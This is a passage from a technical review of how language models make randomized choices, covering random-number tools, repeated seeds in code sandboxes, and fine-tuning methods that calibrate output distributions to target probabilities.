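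When π is one half, every choice fits one of these two rules, so you can't tell from a log of numbers and choices whether a model picked its rule in advance. Gemma 4's choices fit the mirror-image rule in 201 of 480 decisions at that target, but in only 31 of 3,840 at the others. It chose the named letter 70 percent of the time without the tool and 48.5 percent with it. Its choices should have stayed lopsided if it had been picking the rule to get the letter it tends to choose.

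The standard chat format for Gemma 4 and Nemotron makes it harder for the model to stick to a rule. Once the number arrives, the format deletes the model's earlier reasoning but keeps the visible part of its reply. A model that planned its rule only in its reasoning then has to work it out again when it can already see the number. A developer can avoid this by having the model state its rule in the visible reply before it requests a number.

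Requests can also fail because of formatting. The open models had to ask for a number by ending a message with an exact line of text. In Nemotron's first run, only 85.5 percent of decisions were valid. Most of the failures were replies that reached the length limit or requests in bold or other formatting. Foster restarted the run with a higher length limit and software that accepted formatted requests.

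### Deciding to randomize

*Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* tests the decision to randomize separately from the random draw itself. In its game, two players each have seven horses with speeds from 1 to 7, and in every round both pick a horse they haven't used yet. The faster horse wins a point, and a tie gives each player half a point. Picking uniformly among the remaining horses is an equilibrium strategy, though this isn't obvious from the rules. Before each choice, the software suggests one of the model's remaining horses at random, and the model can take the suggestion or pick another horse.

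A model can match the suggestion by chance, so the analysis compares the hypothesis that the model tends to follow the suggestions with the hypothesis that it ignores them. In the first round, picking the suggested horse multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis by 4.6, and picking a different horse multiplies them by 0.4.

The experiment covered five models from early 2025. The two weaker ones, Doubao 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 mini, mostly ignored the suggestions, even when the prompt stated that uniform choice was the equilibrium. The stronger ones followed the suggestions more often when the prompt stated this. But against weak opponents, they dropped the random choices and exploited the opponents' habits. This may be reasonable, since a player can earn more than the equilibrium payoff against a predictable opponent.

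Foster's game prompt didn't mention equilibrium, so the model had to decide whether to randomize. In equilibrium, Row chooses Top half the time and Column chooses Left with probability 1/k, where a larger k means a larger prize for Row. The table shows how often each model requested a random number, its mean error in percentage points, and how much an opponent who had learned its choices would gain over the equilibrium payoff.

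| Model | Drew at k = 2 | Drew at k = 4 and 8 | Error without tool | Error with tool | Opponent's gain with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99% | 99% | 17.3 | 2.2 | −1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 99% | 85% | 19.5 | 4.8 | 3.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 97% | 94% | 25.2 | 5.4 | 13.7% |
| Qwen3.8 | 96% | 62% | 22.2 | 8.5 | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 62% | 17.1 | 12.0 | 6.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 98% | 7% | 18.5 | 19.1 | 11.1% |

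A player following the equilibrium exactly would have an average error of 1.9 points with the commercial models' sample sizes and 1.0 with the open models'. Only Haiku's average error came close to this. Gemma 4 requested a random number in nearly every decision at k = 2 but almost never at larger k.

One possible reason is that some models use the tool to break ties. At k = 2, the game is symmetric and neither action looks better. Without the tool, Gemma 4 called its choice arbitrary in about 42 percent of replies at k = 2 and in fewer than 3 percent at k = 4 and 8. Haiku's replies showed a similar drop, from about 38 percent to none, but Haiku kept using the tool at k = 4 and 8, so it must have had a reason other than breaking ties.

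For Row, how often a model skipped the tool accounts for most of the remaining bias. Let d be the share of decisions in which the model requests a number, and f the share of Top it chose without the tool. If it follows a fair draw whenever it requests a number, and otherwise behaves as before, then

$$P(\text{Top}) = \frac{d}{2} + (1-d)\,f$$

At k = 8, this predicts that Gemma 4 will choose Top in 99 percent of cases, Gemini in 80 percent and Qwen3.8 in 72 percent. The observed shares were 99, 78 and 74 percent, and the prediction was within four points for the other three models. Each model chose when to request a number, as Foster notes, so these results don't prove that requesting one would have had the same effect in the remaining decisions.

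### Why four models remained exploitable

An opponent could still gain about 4 to 14 percent against Qwen3.8, Gemini, Gemma 4 and Nemotron. The gains against Haiku and Luna were not statistically distinguishable from zero. But Luna may be just as exploitable as Qwen3.8, since the estimated gains against them are almost the same, at 3.7 and 3.9 percent. Foster collected only a quarter as many decisions from Luna, so the 95 percent confidence interval for Luna is wide, from −1.9 to 9.3 percent.

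With the tool, Gemma 4's error rose slightly, but the opponent's gain fell from 24 to 11 percent. The improvement came at k = 2, where Gemma 4's overall share of each action had been correct even without the tool. As Row, it had always chosen the first-listed action there, which balanced out across Foster's prompt variants. With the tool, two of its Row replies to the same prompt agreed 50 percent of the time instead of 100 percent, so it became much harder to predict while its overall frequencies stayed the same.

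Nemotron's main problem was using the wrong probabilities. It requested a number in 94 percent of its decisions at k = 4 and 8, and as Row it chose Top close to half the time. But as Column at k = 8, it chose Left in 30.6 percent of decisions instead of 12.5 percent. If its few decisions without a draw resembled its earlier play, it must have chosen Left after about 29 percent of its draws.

Gemini sometimes requested random numbers that seem to have had no effect on its choices. As Column at k = 8, it requested a number in 135 of 360 decisions but chose Left only once overall. If it had used those numbers to play Left with the equilibrium probability of one eighth, it would have chosen Left about 17 times in those 135 decisions. Gemini may have used a much smaller probability or ignored the numbers, but the frequencies alone don't show which.

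Silva's Mistral model wrote a program for modified matching pennies that sampled accurately but used the wrong probabilities, 50/50. It made the same mistake in a modified game of rock-paper-scissors, where its code gave all three moves equal probability even though scissors should have had probability one half.

Foster's comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the random numbers themselves, because the control prompt left out the whole paragraph about the tool. Offering random numbers may itself suggest to the model that randomizing is a good idea.

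### Code that keeps returning the same number

An agent that can run code doesn't need a dedicated random-number tool. Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run Python code to sample a digit. The programs called Python's standard random functions, typically without setting a seed, but the results were still strongly biased. The isolated environment that ran the code repeated the same state in separate calls, so those calls returned the same numbers.

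This is surprising, because programs that don't set a seed normally give different random numbers each time they run. Python's random module gets a seed from the operating system if the code doesn't supply one, according to the University of Vermont's *Using the seed*. Gu and colleagues suspect that the execution environment set a fixed seed.

Copied memory could have the same effect. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (Brooker, Graf and colleagues, 2021) describes how cloud providers can start programs faster. Initializing a program can take up to a minute, so the provider does it once, saves the machine's memory, and starts later copies from the saved version in as little as four milliseconds. If the saved memory includes a random-number generator that already has its seed, every copy will produce the same sequence. Fresh randomness in the operating system doesn't help unless the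 generator takes a new seed from it.

Brooker and colleagues describe ways to make generators reseed themselves when a copy starts. A program can instead request every number, not just a seed, from the operating system or the hardware. It isn't known whether copied memory caused the repeated numbers in the Gemini experiment, but a developer can still check for repeats by running the same short program in several fresh sandboxes.

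Gu and colleagues got better results by telling the models to seed the generator, for example from the current time. Gemini 3.0 Pro followed this instruction reliably. The Gemini 2.5 models sometimes left out the necessary line of code, and their samples remained biased to varying degrees. Seeding from the clock can also give the same seed to calls that arrive at nearly the same moment.

Sometimes the model's own code causes the repetition. When Gu and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B for 1,024 random digits without giving it a way to run code, it wrote a program that set the seed to 42, with a comment that this was for reproducibility. That program would return the same digits each time a sandbox ran it.

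### A sampler that keeps its state

Gu and colleagues propose giving the model a sampler that keeps its state between calls. A pseudo-random number generator has an internal state s, from which it computes both its next output u and its next state:

$$u_t = g(s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = f(s_t)$$

If every call starts a new generator from the same s₀, every call returns g(s₀). A stateful sampler avoids this by saving its new state after each request, so the next request continues the sequence even if it comes from a different conversation. With this sampler, the model also doesn't have to write a program or choose a seed for every draw.

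The absent-minded driver could use such a sampler. The sampler's state would advance between the two exits, but the driver couldn't tell from the returned number which exit it was.

A shared sampler has to handle simultaneous requests one at a time, or two calls could read the same state. It also can't serve phones that are out of contact with their developer, so each of those phones would need its own generator with a different seed.

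Foster's software avoids repeated numbers without saving a state. It computes each draw's seed from a secret master seed, an identifier for the decision, and the draw's position within that decision. As long as no two decisions share an identifier, each draw gets its own seed. Foster could later use the master seed to recompute every number and check the log.

The numbers must also be hard to predict when the model faces an opponent. Brooker and colleagues note that the default generators in C, Java and Python are not cryptographically secure, so an opponent who sees enough of their output may be able to predict the rest. A cryptographic generator with a secret seed avoids this.

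### Who makes the draw

A developer can divide the work between model and software in several ways. The table compares three designs.

| Design | What the model does | What a log can verify |
|---|---|---|
| The tool returns a number | Decides whether to call it, sets the probabilities, maps the number to an action, and acts | The number and the final action, but not the intended probabilities unless the model states them first |
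| The tool returns an action | Decides whether to call it and whether to follow the result, and may also supply the probabilities | Whether the final action matches the one returned |
| Software draws from the model's stated probabilities and carries out the action | States the probabilities | The probabilities, the draw, and the action that follows from them |

Foster's tool returns a number. In the stated-strategy task, the prompt gave the right probabilities, so Foster could check how models used the numbers. The same check doesn't work in the game, where a model may have used any probability, or none.

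The horse game uses a tool that returns an action, and the software also chooses the distribution. The game's log records each time a model overruled the suggestion. Even a moderate number of overrulings can skew the model's choices if they all go in one direction. For example, if a tool returns A 70 percent of the time and B the rest, and the model overrules half of the B results, the model will choose A 85 percent of the time.

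When software both draws the random number and carries out the chosen action, the model can't misread the number, ask for another, or ignore the result. Each log entry also records the probabilities the model used, which would take hundreds of calls to estimate from its choices. The main risk is that the model states the wrong probabilities, as Nemotron might when playing Column, or gives one action a probability of 100 percent.

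If the developer already knows the right mix, the software can use it directly without asking the model to choose. If a model still makes the choice, Foster recommends stating the distribution in the prompt and supplying a random-number tool. If the model has to find the mix itself, Foster suggests auditing its choice frequencies before deployment. That audit would be much easier if the model stated its probabilities, because the auditor could compare them directly with the equilibrium.

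### When nobody can list the valid outputs

Baldelli and colleagues object that many requests, such as "tell me a random city", can't go to an external random-number generator because nobody can list the valid outputs in advance. That request also doesn't specify whether all cities should be equally likely or larger ones should come up more often, and a random-number tool can't settle this.

The objection seldom applies to mixed strategies, which assign probabilities to actions the agent has already identified, such as choosing one of four servers or one of two letters. Even for cities, a developer could sample from a database. Another example, picking a random number from 1 to 10, takes one line of code.

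The objection is stronger for outputs such as exam questions or names for fictional characters. A model could list some candidates and let a tool pick one, but the tool can only pick from that list. If 1,000 names should be equally likely and the model always lists the same 20, the total variation distance (TV) from the target is at least 0.98.

Splitting the output into parts can help. To name a random city, the model could give probabilities for continents, then for countries on the chosen continent, then for cities in that country, with a tool making each draw. The total variation distance for the whole answer is at most the sum of the average distances at the three stages. Geng and colleagues' method for varied answers is similar.

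If the parts are single tokens, this is simply how a language model already generates text, and the errors in its token probabilities remain.

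## Training models to match a target distribution

Training can correct those token probabilities directly. Ordinary post-training tends to concentrate probability on the most likely answers, but a developer can instead reward the model for matching a target distribution. If this works, the model can make a 70/30 choice in one token, without a tool call, a random string or a seed in the prompt.

### Weighting every valid answer

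In 2024, Zhang and colleagues, who also had GPT-2 roll a 20-sided die, fine-tuned models on all the valid answers to a prompt at once. Let q(y) be the target probability of answer y to a prompt, and p(y) the probability that the model writes it. The loss is

$$L = -\sum_y q(y)\,\ln p(y)$$

This is the usual loss for text prediction, called cross-entropy, with each answer weighted by its target probability. It splits into two parts:

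$$L = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) + H(q), \qquad H(q) = -\sum_y q(y)\ln q(y)$$

The entropy H(q) doesn't depend on the model, so training can lower the loss only by lowering the KL divergence, which is zero only when p equals q. For a 70/30 target, the entropy is 0.611. A model that answers A 99 percent of the time has a loss of 1.389, so its KL divergence is 0.778.

The slope of this loss with respect to A's logit is the model's probability of A minus the target, or 0.99 − 0.70 = 0.29. Training therefore lowers the logit until A's probability reaches 0.70, where the slope is zero. If A were the correct answer in every training example, the slope would be negative at any probability below 1, so training would keep raising A's probability.

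No valid answer may be the beginning of another. Any text that begins with "10" also begins with "1", so without an end marker "10" could never be more likely than "1". Adding an end token to each answer solves this.

Zhang and colleagues trained three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. In one task, the models picked a number from 1 to 10, with a uniform target. In another, they picked a first name, with 200 names sampled from US birth records as the target. The table shows the entropy of the numbers, which is at most 2.30, and how many different names appeared in 1,000 draws.

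| Model | Number entropy, before | Number entropy, after | Different names, before | Different names, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 1.16 | 2.28 | 170 | 442 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.07 | 2.29 | 129 | 490 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.88 | 2.30 | 225 | 479 |

After training, the models' numbers were almost uniformly distributed. Matching that entropy without training would have required a temperature above 10. The names improved less, and their variety fell short of the birth records, where a sample of 1,000 names included 714 different ones. But the models can't have been just repeating the training names, because there were at most 200 of those.

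The training also carried over to new kinds of request. Zhang and colleagues trained models on five of six tasks (names, countries, fruits, dates, numbers and occupations) and tested them on the sixth. When Llama 2 trained on the other five tasks, the entropy of the numbers it generated rose from 0.91 to 2.70. The models' scores on MT-Bench, a test of writing and reasoning in conversation, barely changed.

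These prompts asked for something "completely at random", so a model could do well by spreading out its answers, without learning to follow stated probabilities. When Arabi and colleagues rewarded a small model for valid and varied answers without reference to the target, its median excess TV (the distance from the target beyond a perfect sampler's) rose from 0.477 to 0.663.

Fictional biographies show the same limit. Of 1,000 biographies written by the original Llama 2, 966 were of women, and training on the six tasks lowered that only to 762. Zhang and colleagues got a near-even split only by training the original model on 210 sets of personal details with roughly balanced genders, after which it wrote about 487 women and 478 men.

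### A prefix tree for longer answers

Baldelli and colleagues trained models on prompts that specify a distribution, such as a Gaussian with a given mean and standard deviation. Their method, Calibration Fine-Tuning, has two versions, which both start from a list of valid numbers and their target probabilities. The soft-target version turns that list into a target for every token.

Suppose the valid answers are 10, 12 and 25, with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and each digit is one token. The software arranges the answers in a prefix tree, which branches wherever two answers first differ.

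| Text so far | Target for the next token |
|---|---|
| Nothing | "1" with 0.5, "2" with 0.5 |
| 1 | "0" with 0.4, "2" with 0.6 |
| 2 | "5" with 1 |
| 10, 12 or 25 | End of answer with 1 |

The answers 10 and 12 both begin with "1", so "1" gets 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. After "1", only those two answers remain possible, and "0" gets 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Multiplying along the branch gives back the probability of 10, since 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. In general, the target for token v after prefix s is

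$$q(v \mid s) = \frac{\text{total probability of answers that begin with } s \text{ then } v}{\text{total probability of answers that begin with } s}$$

At each prefix, the loss is the KL divergence from these targets to the model's next-token probabilities. If the model starts with "1" 90 percent of the time and "2" 10 percent, the loss at the start is

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.51$$

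For each training step, the software draws an answer from the target, say 12, and averages the loss at three positions: at the start, after "1" and after "12". The three answers have the same length, so the expected value of this average is the KL divergence between the full distributions over answers, divided by the number of positions. The soft-target loss therefore has the same minimum as the weighted cross-entropy, but it takes less compute when there are many valid answers, because each step uses the model's probabilities along only one answer.

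The hard-target version draws answers from the target without using the tree and trains the model on each one as if it were correct, so 25 appears in about half of the examples, 12 in 30 percent and 10 in 20 percent. Each example teaches the model only to make one answer more likely, so it can learn the proportions only from many examples. Baldelli and colleagues used 32 draws per prompt. With so few, the share of an answer with probability 0.3 is typically off by about 8 percentage points, so the model has to learn from the pattern across all 1,988 training prompts.

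Training took 1,988 updates per model with hard targets and 189 with soft targets. On four graphics processors, the median run took 18 minutes with hard targets and less than two with soft ones. When Baldelli and colleagues trained four models on soft targets for about as many updates as on hard targets, the two versions sampled equally well within statistical error. They didn't test hard targets with fewer updates, so it isn't clear how much of the extra training was necessary.

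### Twelve models and a cost in arithmetic

Baldelli and colleagues trained 12 instruction-tuned Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and GPT-OSS models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. The training prompts covered 24 families of distributions. The test used 12 other families, including Poisson distributions, choices among six outcomes with stated probabilities, and mixtures with up to four peaks.

Both versions reduced the error on the new families for all 12 models, typically by a factor of two to four. The error is again the average distance from the target, relative to the target's width. The table shows this error alongside accuracy on 100 grade-school math problems for four of the models.

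| Model | Error, original | Error, soft | Error, hard | Math, original | Math, soft | Math, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 69% | 48% | 68% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 86% | 90% | 88% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 90% | 89% | 86% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 62% | 2% | 3% |

GPT-OSS-20B's original error is somewhat misleading because a few extremely large numbers roughly doubled it. The trained models are still far from perfect. A perfect sampler would have an error of about 0.01 on a typical target with the 1,000 draws per prompt used in this test.

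GPT-OSS-20B almost completely lost its ability to solve the math problems. Across all 12 models, the average score on these problems (an estimate of performance on the full test) fell from 0.645 to 0.529 with soft targets and to 0.551 with hard targets. Average scores on three tests of knowledge and common sense rose slightly. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on short answers without reasoning traces made the models write less, which would especially hurt arithmetic. This explanation fits the results, but they didn't test it.

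A developer could limit this damage by keeping the trained matrices separate and loading them only for the call that makes the draw. But Baldelli and colleagues acknowledge that when the distribution is written down, a random-number generator is exact and takes less compute.

Training still improved the results when Baldelli and colleagues reworded the prompt by putting the parameters in a different format, adding an irrelevant sentence or turning the request into a question. For every model, the trained versions' worst result across these wordings was better than the original model's best.

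They also tested Zhang and colleagues' recipe on their own benchmark, using four models. It improved three of them, but its token-level error was still 2.7 to 5.7 times that of Calibration Fine-Tuning, despite seven times as many updates. On the older benchmark, with neither method trained on the task being tested, each method did better on two models.

### From distributions to ordinary requests

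Training on numbers also changed how models answered requests such as "name a random city". The share of distinct answers rose in eight of the 12 models, typically by a factor of two to seven, but fell in the smallest Qwen model and both Llama models. Before training, Gemma 3 27B gave one of its four most common cities in 74 percent of replies. That share fell to 15 percent after training with soft targets and 24 percent with hard ones.

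Training sometimes made a model's answers more varied without producing the right distribution. When Baldelli and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B for a random weekday, its most common answer made up 80 percent of replies before training and about 40 percent after, still well above an even share.

Results were mixed on the exam-writing task that Zhao and colleagues used, where models should spread the correct answers evenly over A, B, C and D. With soft targets, Qwen3-14B's total variation distance (TV) fell from 0.28 to 0.18. GPT-OSS-20B's TV fell from 0.17 to 0.06, but the share of its questions in the required format dropped from 100 to 21 percent. Llama 3.2 3B, which had placed its answers fairly evenly, got worse, with its TV rising from 0.07 to 0.19.

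*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) also fine-tunes models on samples, but it mainly tests whether a model can adapt its answers to information in the prompt. On tasks from data sources not used in training, the tuned models had a lower loss than their base models in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons and tied in the other. They also had the best calibration in 9 of 15 cases. The ordinary instruction-tuned versions of Gemma and Qwen were less well calibrated than their base models in all ten comparisons.

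These results suggest that post-training doesn't have to destroy calibration, though they say less about requests for a 70/30 choice.

### Why a score for the whole group teaches nothing

Arabi and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own replies instead of a fixed list of answers. This normally requires a score for each reply, but when the target is a 70/30 split, only the shares across many replies can be wrong.

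A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), already samples a group of replies to each prompt. It scores each reply, then makes those that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If every reply received the same score, based on the group's distance from the target, none would be above or below the average, so the scores would not make any reply more or less likely.

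Suppose a group of five replies contains A four times and B once, and the target is 70/30. The group's total variation distance (TV) from the target is 0.10, so each reply gets a reward of −0.10. The average reward is also −0.10, and subtracting it leaves zero for every reply. The same happens with any group, however far it is from the target. In a ten-step trial, Arabi and colleagues recorded a gradient of exactly zero at every step.

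Their solution, the witness advantage, gives each reply its own score. For reply i with outcome x_i,

$$A_i = 2\left(q(x_i) - \hat p_{-i}(x_i)\right)$$

where q(x_i) is the outcome's target probability and p̂₋ᵢ(x_i) is its share among the *other* replies. An outcome that is too rare among the others gets a positive score, and one that is too common gets a negative score. The name comes from a statistical function, called a witness, that shows where two distributions differ.

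In the group of five, each A matches three of the other four replies, a share of 0.75, and the single B matches none.

| Reply | Share among the other four | Score | Score minus the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four A's | 0.75 | 2(0.70 − 0.75) = −0.10 | −0.14 |
| The one B | 0 | 2(0.30 − 0) = 0.60 | 0.56 |

The average score is (4 × −0.10 + 0.60)/5 = 0.04. After the subtraction, training makes B more likely and A less likely, as it should.

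Before the subtraction, the expected score of an outcome is twice the gap between its target probability and the model's probability. If the model chooses A with probability 0.8, A's average −0.2 and B's average 0.2. At 0.7, both average zero. Arabi and colleagues prove that the expected update then follows the steepest descent of

$$\sum_x \left(\pi(x) - q(x)\right)^2$$

where π(x) is the model's probability of outcome x. This sum is zero only when the model matches the target.

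Subtracting the average adds a small bias toward the likelier outcomes, because each reply affects the scores of the others. With groups of five replies, the paper's formula gives a training target of about 77/23 instead of 70/30. With the paper's actual groups of 64, the target is 70.3/29.7.

### When the model never varies

The witness advantage can only compare outcomes that occur. If all five replies are A, each gets 2(0.7 − 1) = −0.6, and subtracting the average leaves zero again. A model that always chooses A would learn nothing from a prompt that specifies a 70/30 split.

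Larger groups help only if the model's answers vary at least a little. If it chooses B one percent of the time, about 47 percent of groups of 64 will contain at least one B. But if the logits for the two answers are 14 apart, as GPT-4o's were on some targets, only about one group in 19,000 will contain one. Training on prompts where the model's answers vary might carry over to the others. A developer could also start with cross-entropy, which supplies the missing answer directly, and switch to the witness advantage once both answers appear. Arabi and colleagues didn't need to do this because the small model they trained already gave varied answers.

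They tested two simpler rewards. One split 256 replies into four subgroups, scored each subgroup by its distance from the target, and subtracted the average of the four scores. This avoids the zero, but every reply in a subgroup still gets the same score, whether its outcome was too common or too rare. For most of the training distributions, the median TV started and ended at 0.55. On new families of distributions, though, this reward did nearly as well as the witness advantage.

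The other reward kept only the sign of each score, so a reply earned 1 if its outcome was too rare among the other replies and −1 if it was too common. This worked about as well as the full score except on rare outcomes. With 64 replies, an outcome with a target of 0.1 percent looks too common if even one other reply has it and too rare if none does. The expected reward for such an outcome stays positive until the model gives it a probability of about 1.1 percent, so an agent that should audit one tax return in 1,000 would audit about 11.

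### Accuracy and side effects compared

Arabi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 80 targets from five families of distributions, which took about an hour on one graphics processor. They also trained the same model on the same targets with cross-entropy. The table shows the median excess TV and the scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and IFEval, a test of following instructions.

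| | Untrained | Cross-entropy | Witness advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training targets | 0.477 | 0.053 | 0.101 |
| New parameters, same families | 0.483 | 0.094 | 0.161 |
| New families | 0.589 | 0.406 | 0.376 |
| MMLU | 58.4% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| IFEval | 51.2% | 28.1% | 52.8% |

The first two rows leave out one family, the Zipf distributions, which have many rare outcomes.

Cross-entropy was more accurate on familiar families, and the witness advantage was slightly more accurate on new ones, where it removed 36 percent of the error and cross-entropy removed 31 percent. But in repeated runs with other seeds and group sizes, the witness advantage removed between 31 and 40 percent.

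The difference in side effects is much larger, but it doesn't show that cross-entropy itself is harmful. Arabi and colleagues penalized only the witness-trained model for moving away from the original, and they trained the cross-entropy model at five times the learning rate. They note that they didn't tune the cross-entropy training to preserve other abilities. Zhang and colleagues used a closely related loss with LoRA and at most 50 steps, and found little change on MT-Bench. A fair comparison would use the same penalty for both methods and the best learning rate for each.

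### The error that remains

An excess TV of 0.376 is still large. Much of it comes from distributions where the model has to work out the probabilities from a formula or description. Training didn't help at all on one new family, the number of empty boxes after balls fall into boxes at random. On binomial and Poisson targets, which were part of the training, the draws were typically still 7 to 15 times as spread out as they should have been.

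The results were much better when the prompt listed the probability of each option, as it would for most mixed strategies. For this test, Arabi and colleagues trained the model on draws from urns with stated color proportions and on answers to opinion questions from different countries, with at most six options each.

| Task | Excess TV, before | Excess TV, after |
|---|---|---|
| New urns | 0.33 | 0.04 |
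| New opinion questions | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Book preferences, a task not in the training | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| Urns and opinions without stated probabilities | 0.31 | 0.11 |

The best of four temperatures reached only 0.25 on the first two tasks. This training lowered the MMLU score by 2.1 points.

After training, a model can still take rare actions far too often even when its error looks small. For a coin that should land heads 0.5 percent of the time, training lowered the model's probability of heads from 67.8 to 4.1 percent. This greatly reduced the total variation distance from the target, but heads still comes up about eight times as often as it should.

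A model can also lower its average error without following the stated probabilities. Arabi and colleagues trained one model on a single target, a geometric distribution with parameter 0.551. On five new families, it removed about a third of the error, as much as a model trained on 240 targets from 15 families. But most of the improvement came from two of those families, and it got worse on two others. It also largely ignored the parameter in the prompt. When the prompt gave 0.155 instead of 0.551, its excess TV on the geometric distribution was 0.44. A test of training should therefore include the same kind of choice with several probabilities.

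### Choosing a method

The methods need different information about each training prompt.

| Method | What training needs | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted cross-entropy | All valid answers and their probabilities, or a sample of answers | The model's probability of every answer must be computed |
| Soft targets | All valid answers and their probabilities, arranged in a tree | Someone must be able to list the answers |
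| Hard targets | Samples from the target | Each sample gives little information |
| Witness advantage | The target probabilities and a program that reads the outcome from a reply | The model must already vary its choices |

For short answers with known probabilities, soft targets are a sensible starting point because they converge quickly and work even if the model always gives the same answer. Hard targets suit cases where a developer has real examples, such as survey responses, but no formula.

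The witness advantage may help train reasoning models because it requires only the final action. Cross-entropy requires the probability of an exact text, but a model can reach the same action through many reasoning traces. In principle, the witness advantage can reward any trace that ends in an action the model chooses too rarely. Whether this works for long traces is an open question, because Arabi and colleagues limited replies to 24 tokens during training, and Baldelli and colleagues turned reasoning off.

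Long traces could cause two problems. The score for the final action would apply to every token in the trace, including hundreds that had nothing to do with the choice. A model trained to choose at random without reasoning might also go back to the more likely action once it reasons, as Qwen3.8 did in Foster's experiments.

None of these studies trained a model with more than 27 billion parameters, and the witness advantage has been tried only on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Larger models may keep their other abilities better, as the math results for Qwen3-14B suggest, but GPT-OSS-20B shows that size alone doesn't protect those abilities. Larger models may also start with more concentrated probabilities, which would give the witness advantage less variation to use.

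The studies also didn't test agents that have to work out a mixed strategy from a game's payoffs. The closest tasks were the urns and opinions without stated probabilities, but counting the balls in an urn is much easier than computing an equilibrium. If a model computed the wrong mix, better sampling wouldn't correct it. To train a model on games, researchers would need the equilibrium of each training game, and they would then need to test the model on games whose equilibria it has never seen.
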